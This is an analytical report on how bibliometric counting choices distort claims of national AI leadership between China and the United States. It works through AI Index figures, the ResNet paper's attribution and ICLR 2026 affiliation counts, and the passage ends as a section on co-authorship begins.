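# How counting rules for publications and patents distort claims about national AI leadership

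## What a claim of national AI leadership counts

Analysts usually compare countries in artificial intelligence (AI) by counting research papers, patents, AI models or researchers and assigning each one to a country. Governments, journalists and think tanks then cite the totals as evidence that China has or has not overtaken the United States in AI.

Many of these figures come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the 2026 edition in *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), which put China first in publication volume, citation counts, patent output and industrial robot installations. The report's chapter on research, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), confirms China's lead in papers, citations and patents, but also puts the United States first in several other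 counts.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patents granted, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of forward citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

Each country leads in three of the six rows. The figures can all be correct because the rows measure different things. A patent grant shows that an office approved an application. A forward citation is a later patent's reference to an earlier one, which analysts take as a rough sign of influence. Counts in a single row can also differ between versions of the same report. The online summary of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models, while the full chapter gives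 50 and 30. The underlying database keeps growing, which may account for the difference.

### Papers, preprints and patents

A research paper lists its authors and, normally, the institution where each of them works, which is called the author's affiliation. Many AI researchers first post a paper as a preprint, on an open repository such as arXiv, before any journal or conference has reviewed it. They may then submit it to a journal or conference, where other researchers review it and the editors or organisers accept or reject it. In most sciences the journal article is the version that matters, but in AI the large conferences, such as NeurIPS for machine learning and CVPR for computer vision, matter at least as much, and many important papers never appear in a journal. One piece of work may therefore have a single publication record, or two or three.

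A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. A patent office grants it after examining an application, and the right holds only in that office's territory. An applicant who wants protection elsewhere has to file there too, and analysts group the filings for the same invention into a patent family.

A paper can have an author who grew up in one country, studied in another and works in a third for an employer headquartered in a fourth. A patent's inventors, its owner and the office that granted it may also be in different countries. Anyone who compiles national totals has to use one of these facts to assign each paper or patent to a country, and ignore the rest. The rule for which fact to use is called the attribution rule.

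### Five choices behind every national count

The attribution rule is one of five decisions the compiler makes. The others are what counts as AI, which records to collect, how to weight the credit and what total to divide by. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (Waltman, 2015) discusses similar decisions for citation statistics in general, and treats the database, the selection of publications and the sharing of credit among co-authors as separate matters. These choices are separate in AI counts too, and the AI Index illustrates all five decisions.

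Claims of national AI leadership depend partly on how AI is defined. Stanford HAI identifies AI papers with a program that checks each title and abstract against a scheme of about 15,000 computer-science topics. This broad definition covered about 258,000 publications in 2024, or 40.9% of all computer-science publications in the database. For models, Stanford HAI uses a much narrower definition. It relies on Epoch AI, a research group whose staff select "notable" models on grounds such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or heavy citation. A country that produces a lot of ordinary AI research but few record-breaking systems will therefore look stronger in the publication count than in the model count.

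Stanford HAI takes its records from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and counts only publications in English. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and emerging technology, adds CNKI, a major Chinese-language database, to its collection and warns that its counts may differ from others as a result. Counts also depend on the types of publication included. Stanford HAI's 2024 total includes roughly 124,000 journal articles, 62,000 conference papers and 62,500 items in preprint repositories, so a count of journal articles alone would omit more than half of it.

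Waltman cites evidence that Web of Science and Scopus, the two main subscription databases, give highly correlated results for whole countries, so choosing between them may change little. But the two overlap heavily and both over-represent English-language journals, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a Chinese-language source would add.

Each paper must also be assigned to a country. Stanford HAI uses author affiliation, which OpenAlex takes from the paper or, where the paper is unclear, infers from the author's most recent publications. The totals also depend on which territories count as part of a country. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately from China, and in 2024 Hong Kong had 15 of the 100 most-cited papers, China had 41 and the United States had 46. Some of Hong Kong's 15 probably have mainland co-authors and so are already in China's total. If six or more do not, combining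 Hong Kong with China would put China first.

Weighting determines how much credit each country gets for a paper with authors in several countries. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which gives every country on the paper one full credit. A paper with two authors at American institutions and one at a Chinese institution therefore adds one to each country's total. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the countries and could give two thirds to the United States and one third to China. First-author counting would give the full credit to the country of the first author's institution.

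The last decision is the denominator, the total that turns a count into a share. In 2024 Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of AI publications, but it kept them in the total. Without them, China's share would rise from 17.8% to about 29%, and the American share from 7.3% to 12%. China's share is about 2.4 times the American share either way, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 17. The share of publications without an assigned country jumped in 2024, probably because the database's coverage changed. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in the same year, and some of that fall may be due to missing addresses. Dividing by population can also change which country leads. South Korea had 14.3 AI patents granted per 100,000 inhabitants in 2024, against 7.0 for China and 4.7 for the United States.

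### One paper under rival rules

One paper shows how much results can differ between counting rules. In December 2015, four researchers posted the preprint *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang et al., 2015), which introduced a type of neural network called a "residual network", or ResNet. Until then, adding layers to a network beyond a certain depth had often made it perform worse. ResNets have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so each block of layers has to learn only a correction to its input. The paper's networks had up to 152 layers and won that year's main image-classification contest with an error rate of 3.57%.

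The method spread to almost every branch of AI. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for *Nature*, ranked papers by their citations across several databases. ResNet came first, with 103,756 to 254,074 citations depending on the database, as Bela reported in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* for the *South China Morning Post*.

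All four authors worked in the same place, which should make the paper easy to assign to a country, but the byline lists only their names, "Microsoft Research" and microsoft.com addresses, with no city or country. Someone working from the byline alone would probably credit the United States, because Microsoft has its headquarters near Seattle.

The laboratory was in Beijing. *Deep Residual Learning* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides on the team's contest entries, uses its fuller name, Microsoft Research Asia. *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), a MacroPolo case study by the analyst Matt Sheehan, reports that Microsoft founded it in 1998 next to Tsinghua University. An attribution rule based on place of work therefore credits China. Some of the four were interns there, and because the byline lists no university, a count by affiliation gives no credit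 to any university where an intern was still studying.

The same ambiguity affects ResNet as a model. Epoch AI records the country of the organisation that developed a model, so it lists Meta's Llama 2 as American. By that rule, ResNet would most naturally count as American too. Stanford HAI uses Epoch AI's data but says a country gets credit if at least one author works at an institution based there. On that wording, ResNet could reasonably count as Chinese, because it was developed at a laboratory in Beijing.

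Crediting papers by funder raises a different problem, because not every paper says who paid for the work. Analysts can count the funding acknowledgements that many papers contain, but the paper by He and colleagues has none, so this method would omit the most-cited paper of the century. An analyst could presume that Microsoft paid because it employed the team, and so credit the United States, but that inference rests on the affiliation and adds no independent evidence about the funding.

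The paper is Chinese by talent origin, the country a researcher is said to come from, which analysts usually infer from the place of the first degree. MacroPolo found that all four authors took their first degrees and doctorates at Chinese universities. None appeared to have lived or worked outside China before the paper. The first author, He, took a first degree at Tsinghua in 2007 and a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2011, so a count by place of doctorate that kept Hong Kong separate, as the AI Index does, would split the paper between mainland China and Hong Kong.

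Assigning the paper by its authors' later workplaces gives yet another result. According to MacroPolo, by 2019 Kaiming He had moved to Facebook in California, Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun had joined the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii, and Shaoqing Ren had co-founded a self-driving company in Beijing. With these workplaces, whole counting gives each country one credit, fractional counting gives China three quarters of the credit, and first-author counting gives the United States all of it. The three methods gave the same result when the authors shared an address, but they differ here because the authors work in different countries.

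Press coverage has followed several of these rules without naming any, producing three different but accurate descriptions. Bela credited "4 Chinese". Scientific American introduced Kaiming He as a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he moved in 2024. CUHK's *IE PhD Alumnus Kaiming He ranked the fifth most highly cited scientist* (2025) presented him as an alumnus of the Hong Kong university.

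A count of journal articles would avoid these attribution questions because it would exclude the ResNet paper. The published version, He and colleagues (2016), is on pages 770 to 778 of the proceedings of the CVPR conference. Kaiming He lists no journal version of it, but he does list one for Faster R-CNN, an object-detection paper he wrote with Ren, Sun and another colleague in the same period. A journal-only count would therefore include Faster R-CNN and omit ResNet under every attribution rule, for reasons unrelated to quality.

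### What "who leads?" can mean

Better data would fill in the city missing from the ResNet byline, but the country credited with the paper would still depend on the counting rule, because the rules measure different things.

A government that wants laboratories and experienced staff within its borders needs to know where people do the work, which for ResNet was Beijing. Ownership is separate from location. Microsoft lists the ResNet paper (He and colleagues, 2016) among its own publications, and a patent's owner can license the invention or sue over it. Knowing who paid for the research helps a government assess budgets and what a funder got for its money. Knowing who trained the researchers helps it assess schools and universities, though the results may reflect spending from ten or twenty years earlier.

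These answers can differ for a whole country as well as for one paper. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points to studies of top AI papers in which authors originally from China contributed at least as much to American AI output as authors from the United States did. Such papers are evidence of American strength when sorted by where their authors work, but many of them are evidence of Chinese strength when sorted by where their authors come from. An analyst who added the two results would count the same people twice.

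A claim of leadership may also rest on whose work others use, usually measured by citations. Such use is hard to turn into national advantage. Microsoft's team published ResNet straight after winning the contest, and competitors adopted it quickly, so MacroPolo judged that any head start for the company was probably short-lived. In Sheehan's account, the larger gains went to the companies that later hired the paper's authors, Facebook in the US and Megvii in China, while researchers everywhere could use the method for free. Sheehan found few clear answers about which country gained more, and a citation count would not have shown this.

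A counting rule distorts a claim about leadership when someone presents a count designed to answer one question as the answer to another. This can happen even when the count is accurate. Missing addresses and misclassified papers make a count inaccurate, but an inaccurate count doesn't distort the claim in this sense if the person citing it uses it only for the question it was designed to answer.

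By this standard the Xinhua headline is fair, since it is limited to publications and patents. Stanford HAI goes further in its own summary, writing that "China leads in research". It bases this on publication volume, citations and patent grants, but the United States was still slightly ahead among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. With ResNet, the same mistake could be made in favor of either country. The four authors' Chinese education does not make the paper the product of a Chinese company, and Microsoft's American headquarters are not evidence of the quality of American universities, where none of the four had studied.

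## Which papers enter the count

Counts of the world's AI papers for 2024 range from about 57,000 to 954,500. They differ because analysts searched different databases and used different tests to decide what is AI. Attribution rules don't affect the range, because these are world totals.

### Three totals for one year

The smallest total comes from the research technology company Digital Science. Its chief executive, Daniel Hook, searched Dimensions, the company's database of publications, grants and patents, and found just over 57,000 AI papers for 2024. Authors in China published 23,695 of them (about 42%) and authors in the United States 6,378 (about 11%). The United Kingdom had 2,747 and the European Union 10,055, so China's count was nearly a quarter larger than the US, UK and EU counts combined. The company's announcement, *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025),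 rounds the world total up to 60,000 but gives no rule for identifying AI papers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 258,000 papers for the same year, more than four times as many. The largest total is in "AI for Science 2025", a white paper by Fudan University, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science and Nature Research Intelligence, a unit of the publisher Springer Nature. It counts 954,500 AI journal papers in 2024, up from 308,900 in 2015 (China Daily, 2025). *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, puts China's share of that total at 273,900 papers, or 29%.

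| Count for 2024 | Records searched | Test for AI | World total | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Science | Dimensions | Not stated in the announcement | 57,000 | 42% | 11% |
| Stanford HAI | OpenAlex, English-language computer science | Topic classifier | 258,000 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Fudan white paper | Journal papers, database not named by Yicai | Not stated by Yicai | 954,500 | 29% | – |

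Yicai's account of the white paper doesn't define AI, but the white paper covers the use of AI in seven scientific fields, which suggests a very broad definition. A chemistry paper that relies on a neural network would probably count. Dividing the white paper's 273,900 Chinese papers by Stanford HAI's world total would give China an impossible 106% share of the world's AI research.

Digital Science's low total probably reflects a narrow test for AI, because Dimensions holds many AI papers. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, a brief for the Georgetown centre CSET, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) found 1.12 million AI-relevant articles in Dimensions for 2010 to 2019. That averages 112,000 a year, about twice what Hook found for 2024, even though the field had grown a great deal by then.

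In these figures, the narrowest count gives China its largest share, even though China's strength is in volume and a broad definition might be expected to favor it. China is ahead of the United States in all three counts, but its lead is 3.7 to 1 in Digital Science's count and only 2.4 to 1 in Stanford HAI's. Yicai reports that, on the white paper's figures, China had overtaken the United States and the European Union combined by 2022.

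### How Stanford HAI builds its total

According to an appendix to its 2026 report, Stanford HAI starts from OpenAlex, which holds more than 260 million records. OpenAlex uses a model to sort these into about 4,500 topics based on their titles, abstracts, journal names and citation links. Stanford HAI keeps only the English-language records that OpenAlex files under computer science. This step would normally exclude an agronomy paper about predicting harvests with a neural network. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), acknowledges that this step may cause an undercount, for example of AI work in the social sciences.

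The remaining papers go through a topic-matching program called the CSO Classifier. Another algorithm derived the program's list of topics from 16 million publications, and 2,369 of those topics belong to AI. The program looks for exact mentions of a topic and then for words with a similar meaning. Finally, it removes outliers and adds the broader topics that include the specific ones.

This test for AI papers is broad, since two in five computer-science papers pass it. About 118,000 of the 2024 papers deal with computer vision, the analysis of images and video. Only 34,000 deal with generative AI, which many people now have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

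The last step is to assign each paper to a country. Stanford HAI uses whole counting and puts papers with missing affiliations under "Unknown". The 2024 shares were 17.76% for China, 7.29% for the United States and 39.25% for the unknown category.

These seem to be shares of credits, not papers. Under whole counting, shares of papers should add up to more than 100%, but Stanford HAI's figures for China, the United States, India, Europe, the rest of the world and the unknown category add up to exactly 100%. The chapter's breakdown by world region also puts the unknown share at 37.3% instead of 39.3%, which would be odd if both were shares of the same 258,000 papers. Multiplying 17.76% by 258,000 therefore gives only a rough number of Chinese papers, about 46,000, which is probably too low.

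### Papers without a country

Papers with no known country push every national share down. To take them out, divide each published share by the fraction of the total that does have a country:

- China: 17.76% ÷ (1 − 0.3925) = 29.2%
- United States: 7.29% ÷ (1 − 0.3925) = 12.0%

The ratio stays at 2.4 because both shares go through the same division.

The corrected shares are good estimates only if the unknown papers divide among countries in the same way as the known ones. The ratio needs a weaker assumption, that Chinese and American papers lack addresses equally often. Neither assumption is safe, because OpenAlex fills in missing addresses from earlier publications, which fails for people who have published little. A country with many first-time authors would therefore lose more papers than a country with an older research workforce. The unknown papers are also not a random sample, since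 in 2023 they made up 20.7% of publications but drew only 7.5% of citations.

Even so, only an extreme bias would change the leader. China is 10.5 percentage points ahead in the published figures, and papers of unknown country make up 39.25% of the total. For the United States to draw level, its share of those unknown papers would have to exceed China's by about 27 percentage points, for example 42% to 15%. Among papers with a known country, the United States has 12% and China has 29%.

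The size of China's lead is more sensitive to the unknown papers. If 20% of them were Chinese and 20% American, China would have 25.6% of the total and the United States 15.1%, and the ratio would fall from 2.4 to 1.7.

### The fall from 23.2% to 17.8%

In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI put China's share of AI publications at 23.2% for 2023. That share appears to have fallen to 17.8% in 2024, but the share of publications classed as unknown almost doubled over the same year.

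| | Published, 2023 | Published, 2024 | Unknowns removed, 2023 | Unknowns removed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | – | – |

China, Europe, India and the United States all lost share in the published figures. Read literally, the figures would mean that all four published fewer AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, although the world total rose by 6%. Without the unknown papers, China's share is unchanged between the two years and the American share rises slightly.

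The breakdown by type of institution changed just as abruptly. For 2023, Stanford HAI attributed 84.5% of China's AI papers to academic institutions and 7.0% to government ones. For 2024, the figures were 54.7% and 25.1%. Research systems don't change that much in a year, so the cause is much more likely to be a change in how OpenAlex or Stanford HAI labels institutions.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes its own AI figures from OpenAlex and noticed a break in the same year. Its *OpenAlex Methodological note* attributes the drop in OpenAlex's 2024 data to changes in data processing and outside limits on availability, and calls these "mostly one-time shifts or temporary breaks".

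The exact match at 29.2% is partly luck. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI says the American share fell by 3 percentage points, but the figures published in the two editions differ by only 1.9. Stanford HAI has probably revised its 2023 figure upward since the earlier edition. If so, comparing editions mixes revisions with real change, which is another reason not to cite the fall from 23.2% to 17.8% as evidence that Chinese AI research shrank.

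### The same database and twice the share

A count based on OpenAlex can also give China twice the share that Stanford HAI reports. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) puts China at 35.9% of the world's AI publications in 2025 and the United States at 12.0%. Hung used OpenAlex data that the OECD had already sorted and put online.

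Hung's figures and Stanford HAI's cover different years, use different denominators and apply different tests for which papers count as AI. They also weight credit differently, since Hung uses fractional counting. Hung also gives a figure for 2024, so readers can separate some of these differences.

| Step | China's share | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's published figure for 2024 | 17.8% | – |
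| Leave out papers with no known country | 29.2% | +11.5 |
| Change the AI test, the counting method and the data download (Hung, 2024) | 33.1% | +3.9 |
| Move from 2024 to 2025 (Hung, 2025) | 35.9% | +2.8 |

The difference in denominators accounts for most of the 18.2-point gap. It contributes 11.5 points if adjusted for first, as in the table, and about 14 if adjusted for last. This step relies on Hung's statement that all countries' shares add up to 100% each year, which means there is no unknown category. According to the OECD's note, OpenAlex has affiliations for only about 51% of AI publications, so Hung's 35.9% is probably a share of little more than half of the papers. Readers can't tell this from Hung's percentages, whereas Stanford HAI publishes its unknown share, so anyone can redo the division.

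The 3.9 points in the middle step are harder to divide up, but fractional counting probably accounts for few of them. Yicai reports that China and the United States wrote 12,200 AI papers together in 2024, about 4.5% of China's total in the white paper. If China got half a credit for each of these, its count would fall by a little over 2%, or well under one point of world share. Joint papers with other countries would lower the count somewhat further. But the world total of credits would shrink too, so China's share could rise or fall.

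The remaining possible explanations are the test for AI and the state of the database on the day of the download. The OECD counts a paper only if OpenAlex has tagged it as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", so it leaves out papers on computer vision, speech recognition or language processing that have neither tag. Stanford HAI uses its own classifier instead of these tags. The choice of test seems to affect the comparison between countries as well as China's share. Hung's year-on-year figures imply an American share of about 11.2% in 2024, which makes China's lead nearly 3 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 in Stanford HAI's data. Removing the unknown papers cannot explain that difference, because it does not change the ratio. Fractional counting may explain some of it, since US-China joint papers make up a larger share of the smaller American total than of China's.

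The last 2.8 points, which come from the change of year, are provisional. Hung warns that OpenAlex may not yet have indexed work from late 2025, and the shares will change if records from some countries arrive later than others. Stanford HAI avoids this problem by waiting, so its 2026 edition stops at 2024.

Some movements in Hung's longer series are also hard to believe. China's share drops from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, and later jumps from 23.7% in 2021 to 29.2% in 2022. Hung attributes China's rise largely to government strategy and investment, which may well be right for the long run. But according to Murdick and colleagues, China was quickly gaining ground in highly cited AI papers between 2010 and 2015, so the fall of two fifths in its share of all AI papers looks more like a change in what the database holds than a real decline.

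### Which AI, and in which language

Murdick and colleagues tested how much the definition of AI changes the count. They applied three definitions to English-language articles from 2010 to 2019. The first was a list of more than a hundred keywords and patterns. The second, which the AI Index used at the time, was a method from the publisher Elsevier that gives keywords different weights. The third was CSET's own model, trained on the subject tags that authors choose when they post papers on arXiv. The keyword list found 1.08 million AI articles, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and CSET's model 1.73 million. Only 504,000 articles met all three definitions, 19% of those that met at least one.

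CSET reports that its model did 68% better than the other methods on a standard accuracy score. But the test articles, like its training data, came from arXiv, so the score mostly measures agreement with the community the model had learned from. That standard is sensible for AI research in the narrow sense but would be a poor one for the hospital or factory applications that many governments care about.

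The choice of subfield could change which country was ahead. Murdick and colleagues found that China's share of each year's most-cited 1% of articles passed the American share in 2018 for AI as a whole, in 2017 for computer vision and in 2019 for robotics. In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, China had not passed the United States by the end of the data. An official in 2020 who looked only at the figure for all AI would have concluded that China was in front and missed an American lead in the field that soon produced ChatGPT. These results are too old to show much about who leads in any subfield today, but a single total for AI can still hide differences of this kind.

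Small choices of method can add up to a large disagreement. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, also looked at the top 1% of papers and projected that China would pass the United States in 2025, seven years later than CSET's date. Murdick and colleagues traced the difference to several causes. The two definitions of AI overlapped by only 29%, and the two teams assigned different countries to 10% of the articles. The teams also handled ties in citation counts differently, which matters when many articles have the same number of citations.

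The effect of language is more predictable. Adding papers from the Chinese-language database CNKI will almost always raise China's total, since most of them come from Chinese institutions. Stanford HAI's total leaves out everything published in Chinese, as did the 2020 comparison. CSET's later counts include CNKI, and CSET publishes trends with and without it.

Whether Chinese-language papers belong in the count depends on what the analyst wants to know. A measure of how much AI research China carries out should include them. They matter less to a study of what researchers elsewhere are reading, because few people outside China can read them. CSET accepts that it is sometimes right to count Chinese- and English-language papers separately, but argues that a combined count gives a broader view. An English-only count probably understates China's lead in volume, so it is weak support for the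 complaint that publication figures exaggerate China's standing.

### The case for a broad database

Stanford HAI concedes that volume does not measure quality and that databases miss some research, but argues that applying the same method every year shows how the field is moving. This is a good argument when the method's errors stay the same from year to year. If the classifier always lets in too many computer-vision papers, for example, the total will be too high but the trend may still be right. A narrower, hand-picked collection might describe one year better but be much harder to repeat.

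The argument is weaker when the database changes, as OpenAlex did in 2024. Stanford HAI has also used OpenAlex only since the 2025 edition. Earlier editions relied on outside providers that used different data and identified AI differently, so figures copied from them do not form a consistent series with the newer ones.

Murdick and colleagues recommend combining databases. Microsoft Academic Graph, the predecessor of OpenAlex, was their largest source and held 90% of the AI articles they found. Dimensions held 65% and Web of Science 48%, but together they added more than 171,000 articles that Microsoft Academic Graph lacked. The years in which China, the European Union and the United States overtook one another differed by one to three years depending on which of the three databases they used.

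When databases are merged, the same article may appear in several of them with different dates, addresses and citation counts, and analysts have to decide which version to use. CSET treated records as one article if they matched on at least three items, such as title, abstract, year or authors' surnames. Each added source requires more of these decisions, and outsiders will find the merged count harder to check than a count from one open database.

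The broad count is more reliable for comparing China with the United States over time than the headline shares suggest. China's share was 2.5 times the American share in 2023 and 2.4 times in 2024, even though both countries' published shares fell by about a fifth.

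## Crediting a paper by its authors' addresses

Analysts can use authors' addresses to credit a counted paper to countries in several ways. A paper from four institutions in two countries can add anything from zero to three credits to a country's total.

### One paper, seven results

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) uses an invented paper to compare counting methods. To see how the methods treat China and the United States, suppose a similar paper has five authors. The first three work at three different Chinese universities, and the last two work at the same American university. The fifth is the corresponding author, who answers questions about the paper and is often the senior member of the team.

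The formulas for these methods apply to one country at a time. *A* is the number of authors on the paper, and *a* is the number who work in that country. *N* is the number of institutions on the paper, and *n* is the number in that country. *K* is the number of countries on the paper.

| Method | Credit to a country | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 if *n* ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
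| Counting each institution once | *n* | 3 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by country | 1/*K* if *n* ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fractional counting by institution | *n*/*N* | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fractional counting by author | *a*/*A* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First-author counting | 1 if the first author works there, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corresponding-author counting | 1 if the corresponding author works there, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

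A country's total is the sum of its credits over all papers. Under the last five methods the credits for each paper add up to 1, so the world total equals the number of papers. Whole counting adds 2 to the world total for this paper. Counting each institution once adds 4, so under this method a paper gets more weight the more institutions it lists, even if they are all in one country.

When credits outnumber papers, a country's "share" can mean its share of papers or its share of credits. If the invented paper were the only one in the world, whole counting would give each of its two countries 100% of papers and 50% of credits.

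Counting each institution once also makes a country's credit depend on how its institutions are organized. If two of the three Chinese universities merged, China's credit would drop from 3 to 2, though the same people had done the same research. Fractional counting by institution would produce a smaller drop, from 0.75 to 0.67. With fractional counting by author, China's credit would stay at 0.6.

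Waltman and van Eck prefer to divide credit by author for a similar reason. In their example, a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Dividing by organisation gives each organisation half the credit, although the first probably did much more of the work. They also accept dividing by address, which gives a university listed with two departments two portions. This is easier to apply because nobody has to decide whether, say, a university and its medical centre are one organisation.

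### The viral chart from ICLR 2026

Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, collected the affiliations printed on 5,356 papers accepted at the April 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading machine-learning conferences. A chart of the results went viral. It gave mainland China about 44% and the United States about 32%, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua University alone had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT. Lopushanskyy's full dataset also includes a fractional count by institution, in which mainland China has 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

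Fractional counting probably accounts for only about a third of the 16-percentage-point drop in China's share between these figures, because the denominator changed too.

The chart credited each institution once for every paper it appeared on, and it covered only the 50 institutions with the most papers. The 44% is therefore a share of those 50 institutions' credits, not of the conference's papers. The newspaper gives the fractional figures as shares "of the total", which seems to mean everything in the dataset. That total includes affiliations with no known country. Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, notes that some authors gave only something like "Department of Computer Science", so many entries in Lopushanskyy's data are labelled "Other".

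AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026), a separate analysis of the same conference, helps to distinguish these changes. It also uses the addresses printed in the papers, and attributes about 40% of affiliations to Chinese institutions and about 30% to American ones. These percentages are for poster papers, which make up almost the whole conference. SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* gives what appear to be the totals behind them: 5,000 for China, 3,785 for the United States, 1,594 for Europe and 2,192 for everywhere else.

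These figures are almost certainly institution credits, although SuanNi calls them papers, because 5,000 papers would be 93% of the conference. The Chinese total is the exact sum of 3,754 for universities and research institutes and 1,246 for companies, with no allowance for papers that have both. The total for all regions is 12,571, or about 2.3 institutions per paper, which is too many to have plausibly come from only 50 institutions. Tsinghua has 331 papers in this count and 332 in Lopushanskyy's, so the two analyses seem to count the same thing and differ mainly in how many institutions they cover.

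China and the United States together hold 70% of the credits in this wider count, but only 56.4% in Lopushanskyy's fractional count. Switching to fractional counting could lower their combined share somewhat, if papers from other countries tend to list fewer institutions. A simpler explanation is the "Other" label. If the combined share would otherwise have stayed at 70%, about a fifth of the fractional credit has no country, and the change breaks down roughly like this:

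| Count | China | United States | China's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each institution once, top 50 only | 44% | 32% | 12 |
| Each institution once, wider set | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| Fractional by institution, known countries only (estimate) | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Fractional by institution, everything | 28.1% | 28.3% | −0.2 |

On this estimate, fractional counting removes about 10 points of China's 12-point lead by lowering China's share by about 5 points and raising the American share by about 5. The published figures don't show the American gain because affiliations with no country then lower both countries' shares by about 7 points.

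The order of the two countries in the last row means very little. They are 0.2 points apart, and the credit not assigned to any country may be a hundred times larger than that. A slight difference in how often each country's researchers give only "Department of Computer Science" as their address would decide which country ranks first. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, a 2025 position paper, avoids part of this problem in its count of papers at ICLR and two similar conferences. It splits each paper equally among its affiliations, as Lopushanskyy does, but leaves out unknown addresses before calculating shares.

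Fractional counting can close China's lead of 40 to 30 only if Chinese papers list more institutions than American ones, so that the average Chinese credit is worth about three quarters as much as the average American credit. For example, if a typical American credit came from a paper with two institutions, and was therefore worth 0.5, a typical Chinese credit would have to be worth about 0.375.

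There is some independent evidence that Chinese institutions write many papers together. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) ranks institutions by the number of conference papers written jointly by a university and a company. Nine of the top ten universities are Chinese, and the two leading company laboratories, Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba, each have more than 500 such papers. A paper by Zhejiang University and Alibaba gives China two credits in the viral chart and one in a fractional count. The ranking uses totals rather than rates, so some of the Chinese dominance may only reflect how many papers Chinese institutions publish.

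The top of the table changes little in Lopushanskyy's first-author ranking. Tsinghua is still first, with 174 papers, followed by Zhejiang, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Peking universities. So Tsinghua supplied the first author on about half of its papers. The South China Morning Post gives no national totals by first author, and these four universities could top the list even if China did not have the largest share overall.

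The newspaper also doesn't give a whole count by country, the natural figure for a claim about countries. Sallan produced one for the previous year's conference, ICLR 2025, with the United States first and China second. But Sallan could find only 504 of that conference's papers in the Scopus database, while the conference-statistics site Paper Copilot lists 3,703 accepted papers. Those 504 may not be typical of the rest, so the count is weak evidence that the United States led in 2025 and no evidence about 2026.

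### Why the same change favoured China in 2016

Fractional counting brought the United States level with China at ICLR, but it moved China ahead of the United States in figures for all of science in 2016.

Singh, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *India's rank and global share in scientific research*, investigated why official reports ranked India anywhere from third to ninth in the world. They compared whole and fractional counting for 20 countries, using US National Science Foundation figures based on Scopus.

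| 2016, all science | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Whole count | 541,080 | 483,862 |
| Fractional count | 427,265 | 438,349 |
| Credit lost | 21.0% | 9.4% |
| Papers with foreign co-authors | 36.8% | 20.3% |

The United States leads by about 57,000 papers in the whole count and trails by about 11,000 in the fractional count. Other countries changed rank by more. The United Kingdom, with foreign co-authors on 57.7% of its papers, fell from third to sixth, while India, with 17.6%, rose from fifth to third.

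When an analyst starts from a whole count by country and then divides the credit for each paper, a country loses credit only on its international papers, because papers written entirely within one country keep their full credit. The United States had about twice as many international papers as China and lost an average of 0.57 credits on each, compared with 0.46 for China. American institutions therefore had, on average, a smaller part in their international papers than Chinese institutions had in theirs.

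The viral ICLR chart instead credits each institution on a paper once, so a paper from several Chinese institutions adds several credits to China's total. Fractional counting removes the extra credits, which a whole count by country would not include. Whether fractional counting raises or lowers a country's share therefore depends on the counting method it replaces, as well as on how each country's researchers collaborate.

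For the same reason, an analyst can't use the 2016 result to correct present-day AI counts. It covers all sciences, and both countries' collaboration habits may have changed in ten years. *A discussion of measuring the top-1 percent most-highly cited publications* (2022) also reports a larger drop in the American figure than in the Chinese one when very highly cited papers are counted fractionally instead of whole. But its whole counts are for 2015 to 2019 and its fractional counts for 2010 to 2016, so part of the difference may come from changes between those periods.

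### How much US-China co-authorship can explain

Papers written jointly by Americans and Chinese are too few to account for much of this, although these are the papers the two countries have to share.

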